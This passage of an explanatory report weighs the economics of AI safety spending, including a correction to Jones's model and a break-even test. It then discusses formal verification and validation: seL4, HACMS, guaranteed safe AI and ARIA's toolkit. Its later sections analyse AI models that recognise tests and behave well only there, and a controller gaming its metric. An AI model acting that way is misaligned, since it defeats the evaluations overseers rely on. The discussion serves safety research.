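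Spending on AI itself is far larger. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic has ordered about $800 billion worth of future computing capacity, and that its five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver. All the foundations together give about 1% of that annual cost. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) likewise describes spending on safety and alignment research as tiny beside the AI industry's research budget, and cites an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety.

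Some people have proposed giving safety a fixed share of computing power or research budgets. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to alignment in 2023, and that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI's pledge was smaller than it sounds, because it covered only computing power secured by 2023 and was spread over four years. You finds that OpenAI's spending on computing has grown about threefold a year. If its computing power grew at the same rate, it was 27 times larger after three years, and 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the 2026 amount.

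Gan models what a larger share might achieve. A company starts with 50% of its computing power on making AI more capable, 5% on safety and 45% on customers. It then moves computing power from customers to safety, more heavily at the beginning. Customers lose about two months' worth of services, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% or, in a milder scenario, from 25% to 14%. Gan assumes both the starting probabilities and the rate at which computing power turns into safety knowledge, and he describes the results as a conditional scenario rather than an estimate. A share well above 5% could be worth the lost services if safety research works about as well as he assumes.

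Deciding how much to spend on AI safety requires comparing the cost with the value of the reduction in risk. The low ratio of safety spending to AI spending doesn't show that safety spending is too low, just as a sprinkler system isn't inadequate because it costs far less than the building.

### Jones's model

Jones starts from the value American agencies use when deciding whether a road or pollution rule is worth its cost, which is about $10 million for each life they expect it to save. At that value, freeing one person from a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than the average GDP per person of about $85,000. Jones also notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP to limit Covid, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, although he grants that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

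The model has one typical person, who earns income $y$ over a period of several years and spends $x$ of it on reducing the risk from AI. At the end of the period there is a single chance, $\delta(x)$, that AI causes human extinction. If that doesn't happen, the person enjoys the rest of a life worth $V$. The person chooses $x$ to maximise

$$u(y-x)+\bigl(1-\delta(x)\bigr)\,\beta V$$

where $u$ is the satisfaction from consuming what is left and $\beta$ discounts the future. Spending should continue until the last unit costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in survival, which gives the first-order condition $u'(c)=-\delta'(x)\,\beta V$, with $c=y-x$. If $s$ is the share of income spent on reducing risk, the condition becomes

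$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\eta\times\delta\times v$$

The three factors on the right are:

- $\eta$, the effectiveness of spending: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%;
- $\delta$, the risk that remains;
- $v$, the value of the rest of a person's life, as a multiple of what the person consumes.

Jones suggests 0.01, 1% and 180 as cautious values, where 180 is $10 million divided by the $56,000 that the average American consumes in a year. A society with these values would spend about 1.8% of its income, which is the product of the three.

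For more detailed results, Jones needs to say how the risk falls as spending rises. He uses the curve

$$\delta(x)=(1-\phi)\,\delta_0+\phi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha x}$$

where $\delta_0$ is the risk without any spending, $\phi$ is the share of it that money can remove, and $\alpha$ governs how quickly money removes that share. In his baseline, the risk is 1% and comes due after ten years, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half, taking the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

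With these numbers, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The figure falls to 8.3% if the risk is only 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as today's population. Because all the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in about a third, because in those runs the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

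### The units don't agree

Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs nearly 1.6 years of income, or about $134,000 for the average American. In the baseline, this spending can at most remove a risk of half a percent, which is worth $50,000 per person if a life is worth $10 million. Jones lowers this to about $34,000, less than half a year's GDP per person, because the danger is ten years away and people will have fewer years left to lose by then. People in the model therefore pay $134,000 for protection worth at most $50,000. Even if income is measured by the $56,000 that each person consumes a year, the cost is about $88,000.

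The error seems to come from measuring income and life on different scales. In the formula for the risk, one unit of spending stands for everything people earn in ten years, and Jones explains in a footnote that a year's GDP is one-tenth of a unit. But he enters the value of life as 180 single years of consumption, when it should be 18 in ten-year units.

Later versions don't appear to have changed this. The 15.8% is in both Jones's January 2025 draft and the March revision. Jones's August 2025 slides use the same parameters and report the same simulation results. The abstract of the published chapter repeats the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP is worthwhile in most scenarios.

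Correcting the baseline takes one line. Spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of safety, since each later dollar buys less. After Jones's adjustments for age and discounting, the rest of a life is worth about 122 years of consumption rather than 180. The first dollar then buys

$$0.01\times 0.5\times 0.69\times 122\approx 0.42$$

dollars' worth of safety. The first two numbers are the risk and the share of it that money can remove. The third, 0.69, is the rate at which the first spending removes that share, per year's worth of GDP. Since 42 cents is less than a dollar, the best amount to spend in the corrected baseline is zero.

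The table repeats this correction for several of Jones's other cases and adds two with higher risks.

| Case | Jones's result (% of GDP a year) | Safety bought by the first dollar, corrected | Corrected result (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8 | $0.42 | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2 | $0.85 | 0 |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 | $0.68 | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | $0.98 | 0 |
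| People also value one future generation | 29.5 | $1.55 | 4.9 |
| 5% risk | – | $2.12 | 8.3 |
| 10% risk | – | $4.23 | 15.8 |

So Jones's headline figure of 15.8% applies to a risk of 10%, not 1%. With his other baseline values, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4%, and the optimal amount reaches 1% of GDP at about 2.6%. In his main set of simulations, where the risk lies between 0 and 2%, the correction reduces the share of cases in which some spending is worthwhile from 67% to about 15%. If the risk lies between 0 and 10%, the corrected share is about half.

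This weakens Jones's claim but does not refute it. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Anyone who accepts those estimates and his other assumptions should still favour spending 8 to 16% of GDP. But Jones argued that even someone who puts the risk at 1% should accept his conclusion, and that no longer follows.

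A corrected result of zero doesn't mean that today's spending is too high. The curve assumes that the first billion dollars are no more effective per dollar than the next few hundred billion. That assumption barely matters for a programme that costs trillions, but it matters a great deal for a field that spends one or two billion, where the most promising projects may still lack money. Jones's shorter formula instead assumes that a 1% increase in spending cuts the risk by 0.01% whatever the size of the budget, which makes the first dollars extremely valuable. With the units corrected, that formula gives about 0.18% of GDP, or roughly $56 billion a year in the United States. Both results assume a 1% risk and value a life at $10 million. They differ because the formulas make different assumptions about how much spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

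### A break-even test

A funder can avoid choosing a curve by working backwards from the cost. The test asks how much a programme would have to reduce the risk of extinction to pay for itself:

$$\text{required reduction}=\frac{\text{cost}}{\text{number of people}\times\text{value of a life}}$$

A programme that costs $10 billion in total would pay for itself on American lives alone if it lowered the probability of extinction by 3 in a million. If the lives of the roughly 335 million Americans are valued at $10 million each, they are worth $3,350 trillion, and $10 billion is about three-millionths of that. Each American would pay about $30 to reduce their chance of death by 3 in a million, which is the kind of trade that safety agencies make all the time.

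| Total cost | Required fall in the probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.3 in a million |
| $10 billion | 3 in a million |
| $100 billion | 30 in a million |
| 1% of US GDP for ten years (about $3.1 trillion) | 0.09 percentage points |
| 15.8% of US GDP for ten years (about $49 trillion) | 1.5 percentage points |

The last row also shows the problem in Jones's baseline. A programme of that size would have to lower the risk by 1.5 percentage points, but the total risk is only 1%.

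Three in a million is a low threshold. If the risk is 1%, a $10 billion programme needs to remove only about one part in 3,300 of it. Counting lives in other countries, future generations or disasters short of extinction would lower the threshold further. If the danger is ten years away, Jones's adjustments for age and discounting would raise it, but only to about 4.5 in a million.

The test still doesn't show that any programme meets the threshold. In Jones's baseline, where spending a whole year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, $10 billion would lower it by about 1 in a million, short of the roughly 3 in a million required. Someone who thinks the first few billion dollars of research are several times more effective than that would reach the opposite conclusion, and no experiment can detect a change that small. The test is more useful for showing what a funder has to believe. To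 reject the $10 billion programme on these grounds, a funder must think it would remove less than one part in 3,300 of a 1% risk, which is a fairly confident view about research that hasn't happened yet.

Jones notes that his framework applies equally to other existential risks, such as asteroids and climate change, so passing the test doesn't give a programme priority over vaccines or other protection.

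### Similar arguments

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a similar case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which gives no weight to future generations, can support large spending because a catastrophe would kill so many people alive today, so governments don't need to appeal to the trillions who might live in the future, as many advocates of spending on existential risk do. This matters politically because voters may refuse heavy sacrifices for people who don't exist yet, whereas governments already put a value on a life when they set safety rules. The break-even test is a small version of Shulman and Thornley's argument, and the correction to Jones's model doesn't affect it. They and Jones agree that some spending is justified without concern for the far future. But the correction shows that such concern can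 affect the amount, since valuing just one future generation raises the best amount in the table above from zero to 4.9% of GDP.

Growiec and Prettner reach a more drastic conclusion by another route. They first ask whether society should develop AI that would raise growth to 30% a year but carry a one-off risk of extinction. In their baseline, it should do so only if the risk is below 0.28%. They then assume that nobody can stop AI development and ask what fraction of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to have its benefits without the danger. Comparing that with actual spending, which is close to 0% of GDP, they call the underinvestment "colossal". But this method values a guarantee of safety, which no research programme offers. It gives the most that people should pay if spending worked perfectly, whereas Jones at least tries to allow for spending that works only in part.

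### Invented probabilities and a wide meaning of "mitigation"

Nobody has observed AI cause human extinction, so the probabilities in all these calculations, including the 1%, are judgments, and the survey that Jones cites only collects more of them. In an account by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones argues that nobody needs to believe in a 90% risk before acting, because even 1% justifies economically large measures. After the correction, that holds for a programme of a few billion dollars that meets the break-even threshold, but not for spending 1% of GDP on his baseline assumptions. A better defence of using such judgments is that everyone who sets a budget relies on a probability, even if the budget is zero. A government that spends nothing acts as if the risk were negligible or as if money couldn't reduce it, and it has no more data for that view than Jones has for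 his.

Among the invented numbers, the effectiveness of spending deserves more suspicion than the size of the risk, about which there is at least a survey. Jones's simulations draw effectiveness evenly from 0 to 99%, because he has nothing better to go on. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* ("ooms" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) asked what Jones assumes about how much risk each dollar removes. He does model this, but it is the weakest part of his argument. The commenter also noted that people in the field often accuse one another of making matters worse, and was very worried about what a sudden $100 billion a year would do. Jones's curve can't represent such harm, because in it the risk never rises with spending.

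*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises a different objection, that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and does not consider what incentives it would have to help or harm them. This describes the model fairly but weakens it little, because Jones's starting risk is the probability of extinction, not of misalignment. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of misaligned superintelligence, and a 10% chance that such an AI would kill everyone, can enter 1%.

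More importantly, Jones's "mitigation" covers much more than research. In his Covid comparison, the 4% of GDP was the value of the economic activity that people gave up. His list of possible measures includes safety research, but also slowing AI development and concentrating on narrow systems, such as those for medicine. Delaying a profitable technology by a year could cost hundreds of billions of dollars without funding any research. So even if 1% of GDP were the right amount for mitigation, it wouldn't follow that laboratories should receive $310 billion a year in grants.

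Jones used a smaller figure in a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, where he called it easy to justify spending a third of 1% of US GDP, or about $100 billion, on safety. To pay for itself, one year of that spending would have to lower the probability of extinction by 30 in a million, for example from 1% to 0.997%. The spending would be about a hundred times what foundations now give, so most of it would have to go to projects, and probably to people, that the field doesn't yet have.

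## How far can verification and validation be carried?

The safety gained from a larger budget could depend partly on what researchers can guarantee about a system. The strongest guarantees in software come from formal verification, or verification by mathematical proof. Engineers have verified the core of an operating system this way, and attackers then failed to take over a helicopter that ran on it. AI systems have recently begun to write such proofs, which makes the proofs much cheaper to produce. It is less clear how much anyone can prove about a large AI system itself, or how people can make sure they have specified the right thing.

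### A proof that a power line stays within its limit

A simplified version of the grid controller from earlier sections manages a single power line, which can safely carry 100 megawatts. Every second, the controller raises or lowers the load by 5 megawatts, and changes in customer demand move it by up to 5 more in either direction. An engineer wants to prove that the load never exceeds 100 megawatts.

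The engineer starts with a model, a mathematical description of how the system behaves. If $x_t$ is the load at second $t$, $u_t$ is the controller's adjustment and $w_t$ is the change in demand, then

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t,\qquad -5\le w_t\le 5$$

The controller adds 5 megawatts when the load $x_t$ is 90 or less and removes 5 when it is above 90. The specification is that $x_t\le 100$ at every second.

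The proof is by induction. The engineer shows that if the load is within the limit at one second, it is still within the limit at the next.

- If $x_t\le 90$, the controller adds 5 and demand adds at most 5, so $x_{t+1}\le 90+5+5=100$.
- If $90<x_t\le 100$, the controller removes 5 and demand adds at most 5, so $x_{t+1}\le 100-5+5=100$.

As long as the line starts within its limit, it therefore stays there forever.

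Finally, a small program called a proof checker confirms that each line of the proof follows from the earlier ones. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, just as it takes a while to discover which two numbers multiply to 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 works. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proof checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code. People have to trust that code, the model and the specification, but they don't have to trust whoever found the proof, which is important if an AI system found it.

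Testing can't give the same assurance. Even if demand moves only in whole megawatts, it can change in 11 ways each second, so there are about $3\times 10^{62}$ possible one-minute sequences, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. The proof covers them all because it relies only on the limits on demand. Suppose a programmer types 92 instead of 90 in the controller's rule. The load can now reach 102, but only if demand jumps sharply while the line is carrying 91 or 92. If one test run in 10,000 triggers the fault, a thousand runs will miss it about 90% of the time. An attempted proof will fail immediately because $92+5+5$ exceeds the line's limit.

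But the proof covers all cases only within the model. If the sensor reads 2 megawatts too low, a true load of 92 looks like 90, the controller adds 5, and the line can again reach 102. The theorem is still true, but it assumes a perfect sensor. The engineer can fix this by adding the sensor error to the model and lowering the threshold to 88, but only if someone has thought of sensor errors.

### What proof has achieved in ordinary software

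A kernel is the core of an operating system. It has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a flaw in it can undermine every program on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that a complete kernel follows its specification. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof has 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counted 7,500 of the C lines as verified, because the proof left out the 1,200 that start the machine up.

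If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel can't crash or get stuck in an endless loop, and other programs can't subvert it by sending malformed requests or overflowing a buffer (writing past the end of a block of memory). The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, 600 lines of low-level code and the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, were all correct. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof to the translated code and also proved that the kernel enforces its rules about which program may access what.

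People using the kernel in student projects, or trying to move it to another processor, had found 16 defects in its C code before verification began in earnest. Verification uncovered 144 more. Many of these were simple slips, such as typing errors, but they were often serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole. The comparison is a little unfair to testing, since the people who found the first 16 were not looking for bugs.

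Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into tools and methods that others could reuse. Klein and his co-authors expected a second kernel to need only 6 person-years of proof, which would bring the total effort to about twice that of ordinary development. Changes also require re-verification, which took up to two person-years for one large set of new features. Even if effort grew only in proportion to length, a program of 10 million lines would need over 12,000 person-years at seL4's rate.

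In its high-assurance cyber-military systems (HACMS) programme, the US military's research agency, DARPA, tested whether such proofs stop real attackers. Professional hackers had six weeks and the full source code to break into several vehicles (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*). At the start, they could take over a small quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rewrote most of its software and proved, among other things, that it would ignore any message without the right credentials. After that, the hackers failed to get in.

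In a later, harder test, the researchers used seL4 to separate the flight-critical software from an unverified camera program, and gave the hackers full control of the camera's side. The hackers still couldn't disturb the flight of the quadcopter or of an unmanned Boeing helicopter. When they attacked from on board the quadcopter in mid-air, they destroyed only the camera program. This result also suggests a way to keep costs down, because nobody had to verify the camera program when a verified kernel contained whatever it did.

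The six weeks of failed attacks covered only a sample of possible attacks, and the rules excluded physical attacks and faulty hardware. The quadcopter also originally had no security, so passwords and a safer programming language might have kept the hackers out without any proofs. The camera test is better evidence that proofs improve security, because the attackers started inside the system and the verified kernel was the main barrier containing them.

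Fisher and colleagues also describe an experiment that shows where verified software can still fail. Researchers tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs. CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, had some too, but only in a part that the proof didn't cover and in its model of the hardware. The researchers found none in the verified part after six years of computing time. For the same reason, the seL4 project still runs tests, partly on code that its proof assumes is correct.

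### When AI systems write the proofs

Proof has stayed rare because few people can do it. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in the world. AI systems are now taking over much of this work. This is unusually safe because the proof checker rejects a wrong proof, however convincing it looks.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 12,504 formal specifications, asking for code with a proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in the Dafny language, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The three problem sets differ in size, so the rates don't fairly rank the languages. On the narrower task of producing only proofs in Dafny, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

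Results from 2026 go well beyond exercises. Kan (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, let Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 choose its own approach to a library of 318 lemmas, the intermediate results used to build larger proofs. Claude proved all of them without an expert's help, while earlier AI provers had managed barely one in eight. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) describes a system that produced distributed databases and proofs of their correctness in hours rather than months. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), an AI agent working under human review verified more than thirty published algorithms, some of them difficult.

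In Kan's experiment, however, people had already stated what needed proving. Problems arise when an AI system also writes the specification. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt an earlier system for writing verified code and ran it on simple programming tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs written for one standard set of tasks. Yet 94.7% of the accepted programs included no formal statement of what the result should be, and only 1.9% had a proof that referred to a property in a separate specification. The verifier therefore established that most of these programs were well-formed and would finish, but not that they gave the right answer.

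Those numbers need careful interpretation, because the earlier system's instructions never asked for a statement about the result, and a proof can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the habit of reporting a single "verified" percentage rather than the system they rebuilt. Their second experiment is more worrying. Even in their own system, where every proof does refer to the specification, between 11% and 15% of the verified programs failed tests that the AI hadn't seen.

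Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and the AI specifies only that the answer must not be negative. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, so the checker will accept the proof, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

On one set of competition problems, this second system went from a problem statement to correct, verified code in 7.8% of attempts, whereas AI models achieved 82% in Dafny when people supplied the specifications. The two experiments used different problems and languages, so the specification explains only part of the gap, but the results fit the view that proving is getting easier faster than specifying. Scores can also be too low. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of another benchmark, found that the benchmark's scoring method hid some of what AI agents could certify.

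### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach from ordinary programs to AI systems that act in the world. What they call guaranteed safe AI has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

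Unlike verifying a kernel, this kind of verification needs a world model. Klein's team could specify what seL4 should do entirely in terms of the requests it receives and the responses it gives. But if an AI system designs DNA sequences for a laboratory to make, the danger depends on what a sequence does inside a living body. The world model would have to relate sequences to disease, the specification would set a maximum risk, and the verifier would check each sequence before the laboratory made it.

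Each component can be stronger or weaker, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options on scales. A few points from each scale show the range:

| Component | Weak | Stronger | Most ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, only assumptions buried in the training data | Models of cause and effect that experts have audited | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics |
| Specification | Impressions of human judges | Handwritten rules for a few limited properties | A complete account of what people want in every context |
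| Verifier | Improvised tests | A search that measures how much it has not yet covered | A proof short enough for people to read |

Some researchers argue that testing alone won't be enough for the most dangerous systems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

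One of their examples overstates what testing can show. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million faultless miles, and they would have to repeat them whenever the car's software or surroundings changed in an important way. Human drivers, for example, may become more aggressive once they get used to cars that always give way, as Dalrymple and colleagues note.

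### ARIA's toolkit

Dalrymple also launched a programme along these lines at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. The £59 million programme, *Safeguarded AI*, runs until the end of 2027. It originally set out to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does. ARIA has since changed the plan. In a May 2026 thesis setting out the new one, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current director, Nora Ammann, writes that AI has advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping people build software and infrastructure they can trust, and ARIA has moved £18 million into tools for this.

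The toolkit has four parts:

- **Theory.** A common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. A power grid has switches that are on or off, currents that vary smoothly and weather that nobody can predict exactly.
- **Infrastructure.** A store of models and proofs on which many AI agents can work at once. It can refuse any new claim that arrives without a valid proof.
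- **Interaction.** Ways for people to write specifications and audit them, for example by seeing odd cases and hidden assumptions that they had overlooked.
- **Social integration.** Ways for the people affected to decide which risks are acceptable, and for an outsider to confirm that a proof belongs to the system that is actually running.

The tools will be open source or under permissive licences by default, which makes them public goods as defined earlier. ARIA is applying them to cybersecurity first. Ammann cites HACMS as evidence that verified components can withstand attack, and adds that AI's growing skill at hacking makes the need for such components urgent. A 2026 funding call sought some teams to build and verify critical components and others to try to break them. Kathleen Fisher, who co-wrote the account of HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive, so ARIA's confidence in that programme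 isn't an independent endorsement.

Starting with cybersecurity is sensible because proof has a track record there. But it means the programme will no longer test the boldest claim in the 2024 proposal, that a gatekeeper could make a very powerful AI safe. ARIA gave up on the gatekeeper plan partly because others were unlikely to adopt it and because powerful AI was becoming openly available, problems that better mathematics wouldn't have solved.

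### What resists modelling, specification and proof

Simple arithmetic is enough to model a power line, but an AI system that advises a government affects people, markets and other AI systems, and perhaps nobody can model all that accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model doesn't have to predict everything. In the power-line proof, the engineer didn't predict demand, but assumed that it would change by at most 5 megawatts a second. A world model could likewise let people do anything within a certain range, and the verifier would check every possibility.

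Verifying a system over a range of conditions works only if the range is wide enough to be realistic and narrow enough that safety can be proved. If demand could jump by 20 megawatts every second, no controller limited to 5-megawatt adjustments could protect the power line. Human behaviour often seems to vary too widely for such a proof, especially when people are trying to make the system fail.

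They also suggest including the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and a proof covers $n$ steps, then the system will really be safe with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

The guarantee weakens quickly over time. Suppose the model of the power line has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each second. The guarantee is then 99.6% for an hour, 92% for a day and practically zero for a year. To guarantee 99.9% for a year, the chance of error would have to be about 3 in 100 billion per second, and it's hard to see how anyone could establish such a figure. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend running a system for limited periods, with a monitor that looks for signs that the model is failing and a backup that can take over. Safety over longer periods would depend mostly on the monitor, because renewing the guarantee every hour wouldn't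 stop the hourly risks from adding up.

They also reply, less convincingly, that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then accurate world models must be possible. But a dangerous plan has to succeed along only one path, and the AI can choose a predictable one, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover every path. The AI's knowledge of the world might also be in a neural network that nobody can read. Their stronger point is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and writing them down at least lets a regulator challenge them.

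Writing the specification may be an even bigger obstacle. A rule such as "never give harmful advice" is hard to make precise, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A substitute that is easier to measure may track harm well in normal use but stop tracking it once a powerful system optimises for it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. For example, a grid controller scored on customers' complaints might learn to cut power to the people who complain least.

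Dalrymple and colleagues reply that many useful specifications don't mention harm. A login system should admit nobody without the right credentials. A DNA synthesiser should be unable to make certain pathogens, and an AI chip might work only in certain places. People can also specify the safety of a whole system when they can't specify its parts. Nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but "the car must not hit anyone" is much easier to express. These are good replies for narrow systems, but they leave open how to specify the behaviour of a general assistant that answers questions about medicine, law and family quarrels. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective, which may be true but doesn't make it easier to write one for a general assistant.

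It is also hard to prove things about large neural networks. Klein's team could reason about seL4 piece by piece because people had written it in pieces with known purposes. A trained network is a huge collection of numbers with no such structure for a proof to follow. Ammann concedes that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable".

The best answer is to verify the software around the network. Suppose a neural network now controls the power line and may choose any adjustment between −5 and +5 megawatts. An engineer adds a guard, a few lines of ordinary code that override the network and remove 5 megawatts whenever the load is above 90. The earlier proof applies unchanged whatever the network does, even if a larger network replaces it. HACMS contained the camera program in much the same way.

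The guard works because safety depends on a single number that it can measure. No single number measures whether a paragraph of legal advice is safe, so for a chatbot this method can protect only the systems around it. Verified code could stop a chatbot from reaching the internet or reading a file, but not from misleading the person it is talking to.

When a proof does have to include the network, researchers can look for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easier to check. One kind is a barrier function $B(x)$, which assigns a number to every state of the system and meets three conditions:

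- It is zero or negative wherever the system may start.
- It is positive in every unsafe state.
- It never goes from zero or below to above zero in a single step.

If such a function exists, the system can never reach an unsafe state. For the power line, $B(x)=x-100$ works. For a complicated system, an AI could search for the function, which might itself be a neural network. Checking the function would only require confirming the three conditions, regardless of how the AI found it. For a large network, though, confirming the third condition means reasoning about the network's output in every relevant state, so checking the function could be hard, even though it is easier than finding it.

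A verifier can also settle for showing that the probability of failure is below some limit. Two detectors that each miss one dangerous request in a thousand will together miss one in a million, if their failures are independent. Engineers often assume this about separate physical parts, but it is much more doubtful for two AI models trained on similar data, since a request that gets past one may well get past the other.

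### Why validation is harder

Proofs are getting easier to produce, but someone still has to decide what to prove. Klein and colleagues granted that a cynic could say their proof only showed that seL4 had the same bugs as its specification. They replied that the specification was a third the length of the C code and used simpler concepts, so people could examine it more easily. That is a good reply for a kernel, but readers may still miss what a short specification leaves out. For the power line, "never exceed 100 megawatts" is short and clear, but a controller could meet it by switching the line off permanently.

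Engineers can look for such gaps by testing the specification itself. Vempaty and colleagues describe a check that turns a specification into a small program and runs it on answers already known to be right or wrong. If the program accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7, the specification is too weak. Engineers could similarly check whether the power line's specification would accept a week without electricity. AI could help by suggesting awkward cases, or by finding situations in which two proposed specifications give different answers. People would still have to judge which answer they want, and Ammann expects them to focus more on this as AI takes over the proofs.

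Households, factories and hospitals may disagree about which power cuts are worst, and a proof can't settle that disagreement. Ammann therefore treats the choice of specification as partly a social question, and the programme is looking for fair ways to combine people's preferences about risk. A public funder could reasonably support this work, because a company that sells controllers has little reason to ask hospitals about their preferences.

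Validation also has to cover the finished system, as the definition in *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) makes clear. For general-purpose AI, this mostly means testing, and good tests are hard to build. *Singapore Consensus* notes that benchmarks fail to capture the complexity of real use. Different tests of an AI system's values can also give very different results because of simple choices in experimental design. If a small design change reverses the result, neither version helps a buyer much in predicting how the system will behave in use.

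Tests are also less reliable if the system can recognise them. Engineers programmed Volkswagen's diesel cars to recognise emissions tests. Training could unintentionally produce something similar in an AI model if it rewards good behaviour only in situations that look like tests. Dalrymple and colleagues cite this possibility as a reason why testing alone can't rule out a deceptive system. Any test relies on the assumption that the system will meet similar situations in use, which fails if the system can tell the two apart.

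Some arithmetic shows how badly this could mislead. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $p$ of real cases, but recognises a share $r$ of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will then observe misbehaviour at the rate

$$(1-r)\,p$$

If a model misbehaves 1% of the time in real use, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in them, testers will see a rate of one in 10,000, which is a hundred times too low. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate. Testers can make their tests look more like real use, but they can't easily know whether they have removed every clue. They can also study the model's inner workings, or keep monitoring it after release, though some of the harm may already have happened by then.

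An AI system that recognises tests could look honest in all of them. A proof doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every input in the formal model, whether or not the system identifies it as a test. But a proof needs a specification, and nobody can yet write one for honesty or good judgment in a general-purpose assistant, so people have to rely on tests for those qualities.

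## Does more money for alignment and evaluation research buy more safety?

Most money spent on making general-purpose AI safer pays for training methods, tests and monitoring rather than proofs. There is now good evidence that this spending can reduce the kinds of misbehaviour that researchers can measure. It is much less clear how much it reduces the risk of a catastrophe. One valuable safeguard, reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, has also recently become weaker.

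### From a grant to a lower risk

A grant pays for researchers' time and computing power, but it makes people safer only if the researchers find something useful, developers build it into their systems, and those systems become less likely to cause serious harm as a result. Evaluation research, which develops tests of what AI systems can do and how they behave, also depends on somebody acting on the results, because a test doesn't protect anyone if the developer releases a dangerous system anyway.

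Suppose total spending on safety research rises by 10%. Some of the money goes on higher salaries for people already in the field, so it buys only 6% more working time and computing power. The easiest discoveries came first, so this extra effort produces only 3% more useful findings. Developers ignore a third of those, which leaves 2% more protection in actual use. And that lowers the risk by just 0.2%, because most of the risk comes from failures nobody has found or from developers who adopt nothing. The effectiveness of spending, $\eta$ in Jones's model, is the product of the four steps:

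$$\eta=0.6\times 0.5\times \tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.1=0.02$$

These numbers are invented, though the result is close to the 0.01 that Jones suggested as a cautious value. Because the steps multiply, a discovery that no developer adopts adds no safety, and strong evidence about one step is little help in estimating the others. Most of the evidence is about how well time and computing power turn into findings.

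### Diminishing returns

A simple way to describe diminishing returns is a logarithmic curve, on which each doubling of spending buys the same gain. If the field now spends $x_0$ and its spending rises to $x$, the probability of catastrophe falls by

$$R(x)=k\,\log_2\frac{x}{x_0}$$

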